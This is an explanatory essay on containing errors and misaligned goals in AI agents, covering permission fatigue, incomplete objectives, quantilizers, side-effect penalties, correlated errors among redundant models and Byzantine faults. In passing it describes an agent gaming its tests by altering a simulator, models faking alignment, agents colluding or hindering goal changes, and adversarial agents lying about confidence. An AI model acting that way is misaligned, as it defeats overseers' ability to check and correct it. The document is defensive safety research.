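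The shop could instead resubmit old claims with only the postcode changed. Agents' answers vary at random, so it would need many pairs of original and altered claims to conclude that the postcode affects the answers. None of the six commercial and research guardrails that Pandey and colleagues surveyed compares cases in this way.

### Shared keys and tired approvers

Two boundaries that depend on the same credential or administrator can fail together. If the payment and stock agents share one company login, revoking it to stop the payment agent also stops the stock agent, and the bank's records won't show which agent acted. A cap won't reliably limit the payment agent if the agent's login can raise it. AWS similarly warns against storing emergency plans in systems that rely on the agent infrastructure, because staff may lose access to the plans when they need them.

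People also weaken limits that get in their way. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) gives the example of a coding agent with read-only access to one project. That access is safe, but it is not enough when the user next asks the agent to fix the code. Granting broad access once is easier than answering a new request every few minutes.

Users of Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, approved 97 percent of its permission requests, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks bypassed. To test whether people still read the requests, Anthropic showed 1,053 paid testers one clearly dangerous command each while they worked in a practice environment. Only 13.6 percent refused it, and the refusal rate fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 requests. An automated checker blocked 89 percent of the same commands. Anthropic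 published these results to promote the checker, and people may be more careful with their own files, but the decline within a session is hard to explain except by fatigue.

An agent with firm limits on what it can access needs to ask for permission less often. When Anthropic let Claude Code work freely inside a sandbox, a restricted area with no network access by default, permission requests fell by 84 percent. The drawback is that someone has to configure the sandbox for each new capability, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*.

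People may also pay more attention when they are asked fewer but larger questions. Claude Code's users rejected 39 percent of the plans it proposed, compared with 3 percent of individual permission requests. The shop could therefore ask a manager to approve a higher cap for a holiday weekend, with a stated reason and end date, instead of asking a clerk to approve every payment above the limit. The higher cap should expire automatically on that date, because people will probably forget to lower it.

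## Limiting the loss when the goal itself is wrong

Caps and permissions restrict what an agent can do, whatever its goal. Designers can also restrict how hard an agent pursues its goal, so that a mistake in the goal does less harm. How much this helps depends on the kind of mistake.

An agent loses little if its goal is only slightly wrong for every option. If each score is within $1 of the option's true worth, an agent that picks the highest-scoring option loses at most $2 compared with the best choice, because it can overrate its pick by at most $1 and underrate the best option by at most $1. That limit no longer holds if the scores are nearly right for ordinary options but badly wrong for extreme ones, and an agent that searches hard for a high score is then likely to pick an extreme option.

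### When the goal leaves something out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models an agent whose goal includes only some of the things people care about. The model's world has several attributes, such as speed and accuracy, and people always prefer more of each. The attributes compete for limited resources, so beyond some point the agent can raise one only by lowering another. The agent improves the attributes included in its goal as far as it can.

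For example, suppose the refund shop's agent has a goal that includes only speed. Slow replies cost the shop $400 a day in lost customers, and wrong decisions cost it $100. Each extra point of speed halves the cost of slow replies but doubles the cost of wrong decisions, because it takes computing time away from checking claims.

| Points of speed gained | Daily cost of slow replies | Daily cost of wrong decisions | Total |
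|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $400 | $100 | $500 |
| 1 | $200 | $200 | $400 |
| 2 | $100 | $400 | $500 |
| 5 | $12.50 | $3,200 | $3,212.50 |
| 10 | $0.39 | $102,400 | $102,400.39 |

The first point of speed helps the shop. Each later point does more harm than good, but the agent continues because replies are still getting faster.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that any incomplete goal of this kind leads to the same result, whatever method the agent uses to pursue it, under two conditions. First, pushing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or bad, which diminishing returns can ensure. Second, the omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough. For a loss of any given size, the agent will cause at least that much loss if the attribute's lower limit is low enough and nothing else stops the agent.

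The loss is therefore unlimited only if the omitted attribute can keep falling. In the paper's example of a system that recommends online content, it can't. The system has four attributes (advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being), and the squares of their scores can't add up to more than 100. The best result is 5 for each, a total of 20. An agent that maximises only revenue and engagement reaches about 7.1 on each and 0 on the others, a total of 14.1, so the loss is about 5.9. The refund shop's loss is limited too, because its bank refuses payouts above $45,000 a day, a hard cap that in the model raises the lowest value the omitted attribute can reach.

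Undervaluing something in an agent's goal can be far less dangerous than leaving it out. If the shop's agent counted wrong decisions at half their true cost, it would stop after 1.5 points of speed, and the shop would lose $424 a day instead of the minimum of $400. Even if the agent counted them at a hundredth of their true cost, it would stop when the loss was $2,020 a day. A designer who isn't sure how much accuracy matters should still include it in the goal.

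### Freezing or revising the goal

As one remedy, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider making the agent keep everything outside its goal at its current level. Any progress towards the goal is then a real gain. But designers would have to protect things they failed to think of, and the restriction may leave the agent with nothing to do. If any increase in speed reduces accuracy, the shop's agent can't speed up at all.

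The alternative is to keep revising the goal. At each review, a person tells the agent to work on whatever currently gives the most value for the resources it uses. At first that is speed, because the first point saves $200 and costs $100. A review after one point would stop the agent at $400 a day, but if the review came after five points, the shop would already be losing over $3,200. The guarantee therefore holds only if the agent changes the world slowly enough between reviews. It also assumes that the agent never wastes what it takes from one attribute. Without that assumption, the only way to rule out a loss is to switch the agent off immediately.

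In the model, freezing and revising together lead to the best possible state. But as Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell note, this requires that the agent not hinder people from changing its goal, and a capable misaligned agent might hinder them.

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) reach a harsher conclusion about very capable agents whose fixed goal depends only on outcomes. They imagine a coding agent that maintains the software for an electricity grid and scores well when outages are few and its code passes simulated tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds, then alters the simulator so that its code still passes. Designers could forbid this trick once they knew about it, but there are too many others to list in advance.

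Their theorem says how much information about people's preferences a safe goal must contain:

information ≥ (1/*p*) × *D*

Here *D* is roughly the information needed to identify one safe outcome, and *p* is the highest chance a capable agent has of bringing about any particular outcome, averaged over the environments it might face. If *p* is one in a million, the goal has to identify about a million safe outcomes, because most of them will turn out to be unattainable. For the coding agent, Marklund and colleagues suggest that specifying such a goal could take millions or billions of terabytes.

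That figure depends heavily on the assumption that the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of another. People don't judge outcomes this way, since anyone who dislikes one blackout will dislike the next. Marklund and colleagues extend the proof to groups of similar outcomes that share a value, and argue that the requirement would remain enormous. But the values of different groups are still unrelated, so the theorem is weaker evidence about agents that have learned general ideas of harm.

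They also proved that pursuing even a goal that contains little information about people's preferences can improve on a harmless but useless starting policy, if the agent stays close enough to that policy. The proof shows that a suitable goal and degree of closeness exist, but not how to find them.

### Choosing among trusted actions

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed an agent called a quantilizer, whose restraint is set by a number, *q*. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises the proposal. A quantilizer starts from a trusted distribution of actions, such as the decisions human clerks would make and how often they would make each one. It ranks these actions by how well they serve its goal, then picks at random from the best fraction *q*. The agent imitates the clerks when *q* is 1, and becomes an ordinary maximiser among the actions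 clerks might take as *q* approaches 0.

If *P*(*a*) is the probability of an action under the trusted distribution, the quantilizer's probability *Q*(*a*) is at most *P*(*a*)/*q*. Multiplying both by the action's harm *c*(*a*), which can't be negative, and adding up over all actions gives

Σ *Q*(*a*)*c*(*a*) ≤ (1/*q*) × Σ *P*(*a*)*c*(*a*)

If the trusted distribution causes $1 of expected harm per decision and *q* is 0.1, the quantilizer causes at most $10 of expected harm per decision. Suppose one in 1,000 of a clerk's decisions does $1,000 of damage that the goal doesn't count. If that decision ranks in the top tenth, the quantilizer makes it once in 100 times, at an average cost of $10 per decision. A maximiser might make it every time, at a cost of $1,000 per decision. The bound holds even if nobody knows which decision is the harmful one.

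A simpler procedure has the same bound. The agent draws ten actions from the trusted distribution and takes the best. No action can become more than ten times as likely as it is under the trusted distribution, because it has to be among the ten drawn.

The bound covers only harm, and it weakens if the goal also overlooks benefits. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, calculated by how much. Suppose nine-tenths of the clerks' decisions each bring a hidden benefit of $100, such as a customer's goodwill, while the remaining tenth each do $910 of hidden damage. The clerks' decisions lose $1 on average, but if the damaging tenth ranks highest, a quantilizer with *q* = 0.1 loses $910 per decision. When hidden benefits have no upper limit, quantilization doesn't guarantee any limit on the loss.

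Carey also tested quantilizers on a simulated car, a simulated hopping robot and a pinball game, using recordings of people playing as the trusted distribution. Each task had a misleading goal. The robot scored points for leaning forward, and an agent trained only on that goal leaned until it fell over. Quantilizers did better than agents trained only on the misleading goal in all three tasks. They did clearly better than plain imitation only with the robot, at *q* = 0.01, and somewhat worse in the other two tasks. Pinball was the one task where the theoretical guarantee applied. The quantilizers were neural networks trained on a few hundred to a few thousand recordings, so they only approximated the method in the proof.

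### Why ten careful steps can make a reckless plan

Most agents take many steps, and if each step is a separate choice, the bound can become too loose to be useful. With *q* = 0.1, each choice can make an action ten times as likely, so ten choices can make a particular sequence of actions 10^10 times as likely.

If each step of a ten-step plan is in the top tenth of trusted actions at that point, people choosing from the trusted distribution would follow the plan once in ten billion attempts, while an agent that always picks from the top tenth could follow it every time. If the complete plan did $10 billion of damage and every other plan did none, the expected harm would rise from $1 to $10 billion. The increase is this large because the steps do harm only in combination. If each step did its own harm regardless of the others, the harms would add up and the expected total would rise only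 tenfold.

Applying *q* = 0.1 once, to complete ten-step plans, restores the $10 bound but leaves the agent much less room to improve on the trusted distribution. To get the same bound while choosing step by step, the agent would need a *q* of about 0.79 at each step, so it could discard only the worst fifth of its options each time. For a task with hundreds of steps, it could discard almost none.

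### Penalties for side effects

Another approach subtracts points when an agent changes the world too much. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) proposes penalising an agent for making other states of the world harder to reach. If getting to a state takes *N* steps, its reachability might be 0.9^*N*, and a state the agent can never reach scores 0. Suppose an agent tidies the shop's order records. If it archives them and restoring them would take two steps, the reachability of the original state falls from 1 to 0.81. If it deletes them permanently, reachability falls to 0 and the penalty is about five times as large. *Learning the Arrow of Time* (2019) proposes training a function that rises whenever a change is hard to reverse, and penalising the rise.

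Alexander Turner and colleagues developed attainable utility preservation, which measures an agent's ability to achieve a set of extra goals unrelated to its task. It penalises each action by how much the action changes that ability, compared with doing nothing. Gains count as well as losses, so an agent that obtained an administrator's password would incur a penalty even before using it.

These penalties would do little to stop the payment agent from issuing wrong refunds, because they depend on the size or permanence of a change, not on whether the customer was owed the money. A wrong $40 refund changes the shop's bank balance as much as a correct one, so a penalty strong enough to prevent wrong refunds would prevent correct ones too.

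The penalty also depends on what the designer compares the world with. If the designer compares it with a world in which the agent never started work, an agent that has correctly paid a refund can lower its penalty by charging the customer's card again. Comparing each step with doing nothing at that moment removes this incentive, but it also removes any incentive to repair earlier damage, because doing nothing would leave the damage in place.

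For an agent that works through email and the web, nobody can list the states to protect or calculate how reachable each one is. A designer could use a rough substitute, but a capable agent might find harmful changes that the substitute doesn't measure.

### Evidence from language models

Researchers have published little evidence on how quantilizers or side-effect penalties affect agents built on language models. Carey's experiments used games and simple simulations, and the 2026 results of Marklund and colleagues are mathematical.

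The closest common practice is in training, where developers often keep a language model close to its pretrained version while training it with rewards, as Marklund and colleagues note. They usually measure closeness by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, an average of the logarithm of how much more likely each output has become. Because it is an average, it can stay small even when a rare output becomes much more likely. If a harmful output went from one in a million to one in ten and all others became slightly rarer, the divergence would be about 1.06. A quantilizer with *q* = 0.1 has a larger divergence, 2.30, but it could raise the harmful output's probability to at most one in 100,000.

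Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* proposes training agents to value each extra dollar less than the last, so that an agent with the wrong goals would still avoid risky bids for large gains. Suppose an agent values *x* dollars at 1 − 2^(−*x*/10). A certain $40 is worth 0.94 to it, while a half chance of any fortune is worth at most 0.5. Such an agent would rather accept a modest payment for cooperating than attempt a takeover that might fail. Forethought acknowledges that this wouldn't restrain an agent almost certain to succeed. It is cautiously optimistic that the training could work, mainly because risk aversion is a broad target and easy to reward accurately. It recommends that companies start testing ways to do it.

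### Objections to cautious agents

A quantilizer multiplies whatever harm is already in its trusted distribution. *Embedded Agency* (2019) asks where such distributions would come from and how anyone would estimate their expected harm. Records of clerks' decisions are one possible source, but a sample of 10,000 would almost certainly miss a one-in-a-million decision that costs $1 billion, which adds $1,000 to the average cost per decision. A distribution can also be too broad. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) defines a quantilizer that treats all options as equally likely, so its distribution contains no information about which options are safe. A language model's own proposals are a convenient source, but if the model is misaligned, the shop needs protection from the model's ordinary behaviour.

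*Embedded Agency* also warns that lowering *q* will seem to improve performance while the risk grows, until the agent fails, possibly suddenly. A company under pressure to improve results would have a reason to keep lowering *q*. A quantilizer also has no particular reason to make the agents it builds equally cautious. MIRI replies that handing a task to a maximiser may be so unusual under the trusted distribution that a quantilizer would rarely do it. That reply is weaker for today's agent systems, because their agents routinely hand tasks to other agents.

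Caution also makes agents less useful, most of all on problems that people can't yet solve. If one human plan in a million would work, a quantilizer needs a *q* of about one in a million to find it reliably, and the bound on its expected harm is then a million times the expected harm of the trusted distribution. For routine work such as refunds, where clerks already make mostly good decisions, the shop gives up much less.

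Finally, a limit on each agent doesn't limit what they do together. Suppose ten trading agents each choose from the top tenth of trusted trades, and the market crashes only if all ten sell heavily on the same day. If heavy selling makes up that top tenth, ten independent human traders would cause a crash on one day in ten billion, while the ten agents would cause one every day. Applying the limit to their joint plan would prevent this, but only someone who controls all ten could do that, and the agents may belong to rival firms.

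## Redundant agents, voting and shared mistakes

The ten trading agents are dangerous together because they act alike. Similarity also makes agents worse at catching one another's mistakes. Redundancy means having more than one component able to do or check the same job, and it doesn't help when all the components make the same mistake.

### Majority voting among three agents

Suppose the refund shop has three agents decide every claim separately, and ordinary software follows the majority. Each agent is wrong 5 percent of the time, or on 50 claims a day. The majority is wrong if exactly two agents err, which can happen in three ways, or if all three do. If their errors are independent, the probability of this is

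3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ = 0.00725

or about 0.7 percent. The shop would make about 7 wrong decisions a day instead of 50.

Now suppose 30 percent of each agent's errors have a shared cause, such as a misleading sentence in the refund policy. All three then err together on 1.5 percent of claims. On the other 98.5 percent, each agent errs independently at a rate *q* that keeps its total at 5 percent:

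0.015 + 0.985*q* = 0.05, so *q* ≈ 0.0355

The majority is wrong with probability

0.015 + 0.985 × (3*q*²(1 − *q*) + *q*³) ≈ 0.019

or about 19 times a day. Adding more agents would hardly help. Even nine would be wrong on 1.5 percent of claims, because no number of votes can correct an error that every voter makes.

If all three agents make the same wrong decisions because they value closing cases over deciding them correctly, the majority is wrong 5 percent of the time. The shop then pays for three agents and still gets the 50 mistakes it would get from one.

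Voting can also fail when the agents' mistakes have no shared cause. Suppose every agent gets the day's 900 easy claims right, but on the 100 doubtful ones each agent is wrong half the time, independently of the others. Each agent's overall error rate is still 5 percent. But a majority vote of three agents is also wrong on half of the doubtful claims, so the shop still makes 50 wrong decisions. If each agent were wrong on 60 percent of the doubtful claims, the majority would be wrong on 65 percent of them. The Condorcet jury theorem of 1785, the usual justification for voting, assumes that each voter is more likely to be right than wrong. An agent with a bad preference may meet that condition on average but fail it on the claims where the preference matters.

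The shop could instead act only on claims where all three agents agree, and send the rest to a clerk. With 30 percent of errors shared, this would lower wrong decisions from 19 a day to 15, provided the clerk makes none. The clerk would have to review about 100 claims a day to prevent those four mistakes.

### When 27 programmers solved the same problem

Software engineers have tried voting too. In N-version programming, proposed in 1978, separate programmers each write a version of a program from the same specification, and the system uses the majority output. Some systems used two versions to detect errors instead of outvoting them. On the Airbus A310, two separately written programs controlled the slats and flaps on the wings, and the system disconnected if their outputs differed too much. Railway signals around Gothenburg, Sweden, turned red when the outputs of two programs differed.

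These designs work best if the versions fail independently. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether they do. Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a program to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Every program had to pass 200 random tests to be accepted. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million more tests and compared the results with those of a well-tested reference program.

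Individually, the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and 23 succeeded on more than 99.9 percent of the tests. But two or more programs failed on the same test 1,255 times, about ten times the roughly 126 expected if the programs had failed independently, and on two of those tests eight programs failed.

The students were told not to discuss the project, and the shared faults that Knight and Leveson first examined all appeared in programs from both universities. Programmers working independently had made mistakes on the same difficult parts of the problem. Four of them compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because computers round numbers. More than one overlooked one of the ways three points can lie on a straight line. About half of all the faults appeared in two or more programs.

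By Knight and Leveson's counts, voting would still have cut failures about 19-fold. A program chosen at random failed about 700 times in a million tests, while at least two programs in a randomly chosen team of three would have failed together about 37 times. If the programs had failed independently, this would have happened only about once.

Knight and Leveson concluded that N-version systems may be less reliable than theory predicts. They did not conclude that such systems never work, and they cautioned that other programs might behave differently. Some supporters of N-version programming criticised the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that these critics had described it inaccurately.

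A company can't easily establish by testing its own system that its agents err independently. Butler and Finelli of NASA argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming independence when failures have to be extremely rare. Testing soon becomes impractical even for refunds. To be 95 percent confident that two agents err together less than once in ten million claims, the shop would need about 30 million claims without a joint error, which would take 82 years.

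Cost used to limit N-version programming, since five versions cost about five times as much as one. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people have begun experimenting with many versions again because language models write them cheaply. But versions written by a single model may share more faults than programs written by 27 different students.

### How many independent votes a panel contains

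Many companies use language models to judge other models' work, and some combine several judges for reliability. Kohli (2026) measured how much this improves reliability in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*. Nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, read 1,000 pairs of statements and judged whether one followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer.

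Kohli expressed the result in effective votes, the number of independent voters that would carry as much information as a group whose errors are correlated. Give each judge a score of 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, and let σ² be the variance of that score. With *m* independent judges, the average score has variance σ²/*m*. With *n* judges whose errors have correlation *r*, each judge's score also varies together with those of the *n* − 1 others, so the variance of the average is

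σ² × (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) / *n*

Setting the two variances equal and solving for *m* gives

*m* = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

The mean correlation (*r*) between Kohli's judges was 0.391, so the panel of nine had 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 effective votes. Five judges already provided 1.96. Adding more similar judges can't raise the total above 1/*r*, or about 2.6.

The panel's majority was right on 72.0 percent of the items, and the best single judge on 71.8 percent. Kohli estimated that nine independent judges with the same individual error patterns would have reached about 94 percent. All nine judges were wrong together on 51 items, but fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. On two similar datasets, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. Giving more accurate judges more weight didn't solve the problem, and the best weighting method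 closed only 11 percent of the gap between the panel's accuracy and the estimate for independent judges.

Hard questions could explain some of this correlation, as the doubtful refund claims did. To check, Kohli shuffled each judge's errors among items on which people had disagreed to a similar degree. The correlation fell from 0.391 to 0.060, so difficulty, as measured by human disagreement, explains little of it. But some items may be hard for models even though people agree on them. Kohli also chose a third of the items from those on which people disagreed most, so some of the "errors" were probably reasonable minority readings.

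In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) studied models' answers to multiple-choice questions with known answers. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time on average, compared with 33 percent if they had guessed at random. Models from the same company or with the same underlying architecture agreed more.

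More accurate models also shared more of their errors, even after Kim and colleagues allowed for these connections. Replacing the shop's agents with better ones would therefore reduce the number of mistakes, but the agents could share a larger proportion of them. Kim and colleagues also found that each model used to grade others overrated those less accurate than itself, because it marked their wrong answers as correct whenever it would have made the same mistake.

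### When every model is wrong

Correlation between pairs of agents leaves out something important about the whole group. Imagine two teams of three agents and four equally common kinds of claim:

| Kind of claim | Agents who are wrong in team A | Agents who are wrong in team B |
|---|---|---|
| Late delivery | Agent 1 | Agents 2 and 3 |
| Damaged item | Agent 2 | Agents 1 and 3 |
| Wrong size | Agent 3 | Agents 1 and 2 |
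| Missing parcel | All three | None |

In both teams, each agent is wrong on half of the claims and each pair is wrong together on a quarter, so the pairwise correlations are the same. But a majority vote is right on three-quarters of the claims in team A and only a quarter in team B. If the shop instead knew which agent to trust on each kind of claim, team B could get every claim right, while team A would still get at most three-quarters right because none of its agents can handle missing parcels.

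Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, measured this limit for 67 models from 21 providers. If β is the share of questions that every model gets wrong, no method that picks one of the models' answers can be right on more than 1 − β of the questions. This covers voting, choosing a model for each question, and trying a cheap model before an expensive one. On a set of 330 mathematics problems, all 67 models were wrong on 17, so β was 5.2 percent and the ceiling was 94.8 percent. Because there were only 17 such problems, the 95 percent interval for β is wide, from 3.0 to 8.1 percent. A standard statistical model based on pairwise correlations predicted a β of only 2.1 percent.

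The ceiling doesn't apply when the final answer can be one that no agent gave. For example, one agent might read only the delivery date correctly and another only the price. A method that combines the two correct readings could be right even though each agent's own answer was wrong. A clerk can also supply a new answer.

The ceiling is also hard to reach. On a mixture of easier questions, the best of 15 models answered 92.3 percent correctly, and at least one model was right on 96.7 percent. Chen tried four automatic ways of choosing a model for each question, and the most successful achieved 9 percent of the possible gain, which was statistically indistinguishable from none. When Chen asked a language model to choose, it picked the best overall model every time and so gained nothing.

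### Choosing models that fail differently

A shop that wants varied agents could test many models on old claims and keep those that make different mistakes, but it would need to know the correct decisions. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, developed a method that doesn't require knowing the correct decisions. They collected 38 models' responses to 100 open-ended prompts and compressed the responses in pairs, as in a zip file. Two texts with similar structure take less space when compressed together. After correcting for the texts' length and mix of characters, they used the result to measure how differently two models write.

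Models that differed more on this measure were somewhat less likely to give the same wrong answers on ten unrelated benchmarks (average rank correlation −0.22, after controlling for the models' accuracy and for differences in what their responses meant). Tieman and Markou then picked the 200 most varied teams of five from about half a million possibilities. These teams, answering by majority vote, gave 11.4 wrong answers per 100 questions, compared with 12.7 for other teams of similar accuracy.

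Requiring four of the five models to agree made the varied teams answer fewer questions, but they were no more accurate on those they answered. A varied team therefore helps with voting, but it removes only about one wrong answer in ten. Tieman and Markou suggest the gain is small partly because the available models are so alike.

Using models from different companies is a simpler approach, but it may do less than people expect. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied how often two models accept the same false claim. If they accept false claims at rates *p*₁ and *p*₂ and their errors have correlation *r*, the rate at which both accept one is

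*p*₁*p*₂ + *r* × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) × *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

Suppose two checkers each accept 20 percent of invalid refund claims and their errors have a correlation of 0.36. Both will accept the same invalid claim 9.8 percent of the time. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces this to 8.2 percent. Keeping the original correlation but lowering each checker's error rate to 15 percent reduces it to 6.8 percent.

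Gorbett and colleagues saw the same pattern in 15 models. They trained simple classifiers to detect whether a model treated a claim as true, based on its internal activity. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the rate of shared false acceptance fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 percent. With another type of classifier, that rate rose from 8.4 to 8.9 percent even though the correlation fell.

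They also found a way to detect some shared errors without knowing the correct answers. The shop could ask two checkers whether a parcel arrived before a certain date and, separately, whether it arrived on or after that date. Exactly one correct answer is yes, so if both checkers answer yes to both questions, they must have made the same mistake. The method misses errors that are consistent across the two questions. An agent that prefers to close cases might well give a consistent but false account, since a contradiction would invite questions.

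### Agents that give different peers different information

So far, each agent has given everyone the same answer. A component with a Byzantine fault may behave in any way, including telling different peers different things, which makes it harder for even the honest agents to agree.

Suppose a coordinating agent tells agents A and B whether to pay or hold a batch of refunds, and any one of the three may be faulty. The coordinator tells A to hold, but B says the coordinator told it to pay. A can't know whether B is lying or the coordinator gave them different orders. If B is lying, A should follow the honest coordinator and hold. Since A receives the same messages in either case, it has to hold in both. By the same reasoning, if the coordinator tells B to pay, B has to pay regardless of what A reports. A faulty coordinator can therefore make two honest agents do opposite things.

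*The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) showed that *n* components can tolerate *f* Byzantine faults only if *n* is at least 3*f* + 1. Tolerating one fault therefore takes four components, and tolerating two takes seven. If six components could tolerate two faults, three components could tolerate one by each simulating two of the six, but three components can't tolerate even one fault.

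Four components, a coordinator and three agents, are enough to tolerate one fault. The coordinator sends its order to each agent, each agent tells the other two what it received, and each then follows the majority of its three reports. If one agent lies, each honest agent still has two correct reports and follows the coordinator's order. If the coordinator is faulty, the three honest agents all have the same three reports and make the same decision.

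The limit applies when agents can misreport what they heard from others. If agents sign their messages with unforgeable signatures, they can reach agreement with any number of faulty members. In the example, A and B could compare the coordinator's signed orders and see that it had contradicted itself.

Agreement doesn't make the decision correct. As Lamport and colleagues note, a faulty input device can supply meaningless values, and their method ensures only that every working processor uses the same ones. Seven agents could all agree on a false claim they read in the same case file. The theorem also assumes a limit on the number of faulty components, *f*, but if all seven agents run the same misaligned model, all seven may be faulty.

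The shop can avoid much of this difficulty by having trusted software send each agent the same file, collect the votes and count them. An agent then can't tell its peers different things, and two agents can outvote a third. This setup doesn't protect the shop if the file is wrong or two agents make the same mistake.

### Why tolerating six bad agents in seven doesn't break the theorem

Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025) report in *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* that teams of seven language-model agents can work with six "malicious" members, more than the two that the formula allows. The teams answered ten school mathematics questions and ten questions that tested whether a model can tell harmful requests from harmless ones. Answers from more confident agents had more influence. When the researchers estimated confidence from the models' internal activity, the teams answered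 all 20 questions correctly.

Lamport and colleagues studied a different problem, in which a general's order to attack or retreat had no correct value that the other generals could calculate for themselves. Agents can calculate the answer to a mathematics question, so one agent with the right answer can persuade the others, however many disagree. Zheng and colleagues also chose questions that strong models usually got right and weak ones got wrong.

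Their bad agents didn't behave arbitrarily either. In the initial experiments they were weaker models, such as GPT-3.5-turbo working alongside GPT-4o-mini. A weak model's uncertainty gives the other agents useful information, but a Byzantine agent can claim to be certain. Even without deliberate lying, the agents' own statements of confidence were a poor guide. With these statements, a team whose agents could all communicate with each other got only three of the ten safety questions right.

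A team with only one honest agent also avoids the hardest part of the Byzantine problem, which is getting honest agents to agree with one another.

*Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when adversarial agents lie about their confidence. Four honest agents running GPT-5.6 Sol conferred on problems from a mathematics competition with three adversarial agents that gave weak answers and claimed complete certainty. The honest agents' majority answer was then right only 10 percent of the time under the method of Zheng and colleagues.

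Lee and colleagues proposed that each agent score the answers it receives from its peers, discard the lowest-scoring ones, and revise its own answer using the rest. An agent can discard only answers that score below its own, and only up to a fixed number. This raised the honest majority's accuracy to 93.3 percent. The method limited the harm from discussion, but discussion had no benefit in this test because the four honest agents had each solved every problem before it began. A simple vote on their first answers would have been right every time.

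In other tests, the method helped weaker agents without greatly harming stronger ones. It is also expensive, since seven agents conferring for six rounds make 91 calls to a language model. Lee and colleagues tested only questions with checkable answers and one kind of adversary, and they acknowledge that an overconfident agent may discard correct answers from its peers. Many doubtful refund requests would be harder to judge than these questions, because an agent can't calculate whether a customer is telling the truth. Another problem is that agents can copy one another's bad behaviour.

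### Safety methods can share weaknesses too

The same reasoning applies to methods for making agents safe. Defence in depth means having several layers of protection, so that harm occurs only if all of them fail. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) gives the example of ten layers that each fail 10 percent of the time. If the failures are independent, all ten layers fail together once in ten billion cases. If every layer fails in the same circumstances, they fail together 10 percent of the time, so nine of the layers add nothing.

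Dung and Mai checked seven alignment techniques against seven conditions that might make them fail, to see how far the techniques' failures overlap. One condition is early deception, in which a model learns to fake good behaviour before alignment training can correct it. Another is emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow bad task, such as writing insecure code, makes a model behave badly in many other areas. A third is poor generalization, in which good behaviour in training doesn't carry over to new situations.

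| Technique | Conditions that could defeat it |
|---|---|
| Training on people's ratings | Extreme or sudden gains in capability, early deception, emergent misalignment, work that is as hard to check as to do, poor generalization |
| Training on an AI's ratings | The same five, plus collusion between AI systems |
| Using a weaker model to train a stronger one | The same six |
| Having two AI systems debate before a human judge | The same six except early deception; possibly high cost |
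| Adjusting a model's internal representations | Early deception, poor generalization |
| "Scientist AI", which explains and predicts but doesn't act | High cost; possibly extreme capability and collusion |
| Having people split hard tasks into easier ones for AI systems, then training on the results | High cost, poor generalization |

The first three techniques overlap most, and they are also the cheapest and easiest to add to current training. A company that used them might believe it had three layers of protection when a single deceptive model could defeat all three. Debate and adjusting internal representations complement each other much better, because poor generalization is the only one of the seven conditions that clearly defeats both.

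Dung and Mai reached these judgements by argument rather than experiment, and call their analysis exploratory. Some entries are debatable even by their own account. For example, their table marks the task-splitting technique as not prone to deception or collusion, but they write in the text that it may be prone to both. The table also gives every condition equal weight, although some may be much more likely than others. Two techniques that share one weakness could be riskier together than two that share three, if that one weakness is likely enough to occur.

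They also left out monitoring, evaluation and other measures that limit harm from a model that is already misaligned. These measures may fail for different reasons than training methods do. The bank's limit on payouts, for example, works even if the payment agent is deceptive, so it adds more protection to three similar training methods than a fourth would, even if the fourth is more reliable by itself.

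### Whether agents that share mistakes also share values

Nearly all of this evidence concerns factual errors, not misaligned goals. Little published research shows whether models with correlated factual errors also have correlated values. Tieman and Markou come closest, pointing out that diversity protects a system only if it is relevant to the failure, but their own tests used questions with fixed answers.

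Models that share blind spots may also share habits, such as trying too hard to please users or complete tasks, because similar training data and methods could produce both. Tieman and Markou note that in the 2026 attack on Hugging Face, hundreds of agents took part in harmful activity that nobody had authorised, and few refused. That incident is weak evidence about separate models, however, because the agents came from one company and were in contact with one another.

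But agents that make the same factual errors don't always have the same values. Suppose the shop trains two copies of one model, rewarding the first for closing cases quickly and the second for catching fraud. They would probably misread the same receipts, but the first would pay too many doubtful claims and the second too few. Conversely, two unrelated models could know very different things and both learn to close cases quickly, because the companies that trained them both rewarded speed. Nine agents built on unrelated models like these might have more than two effective votes on whether a receipt is genuine but only one on whether to pay a doubtful claim.

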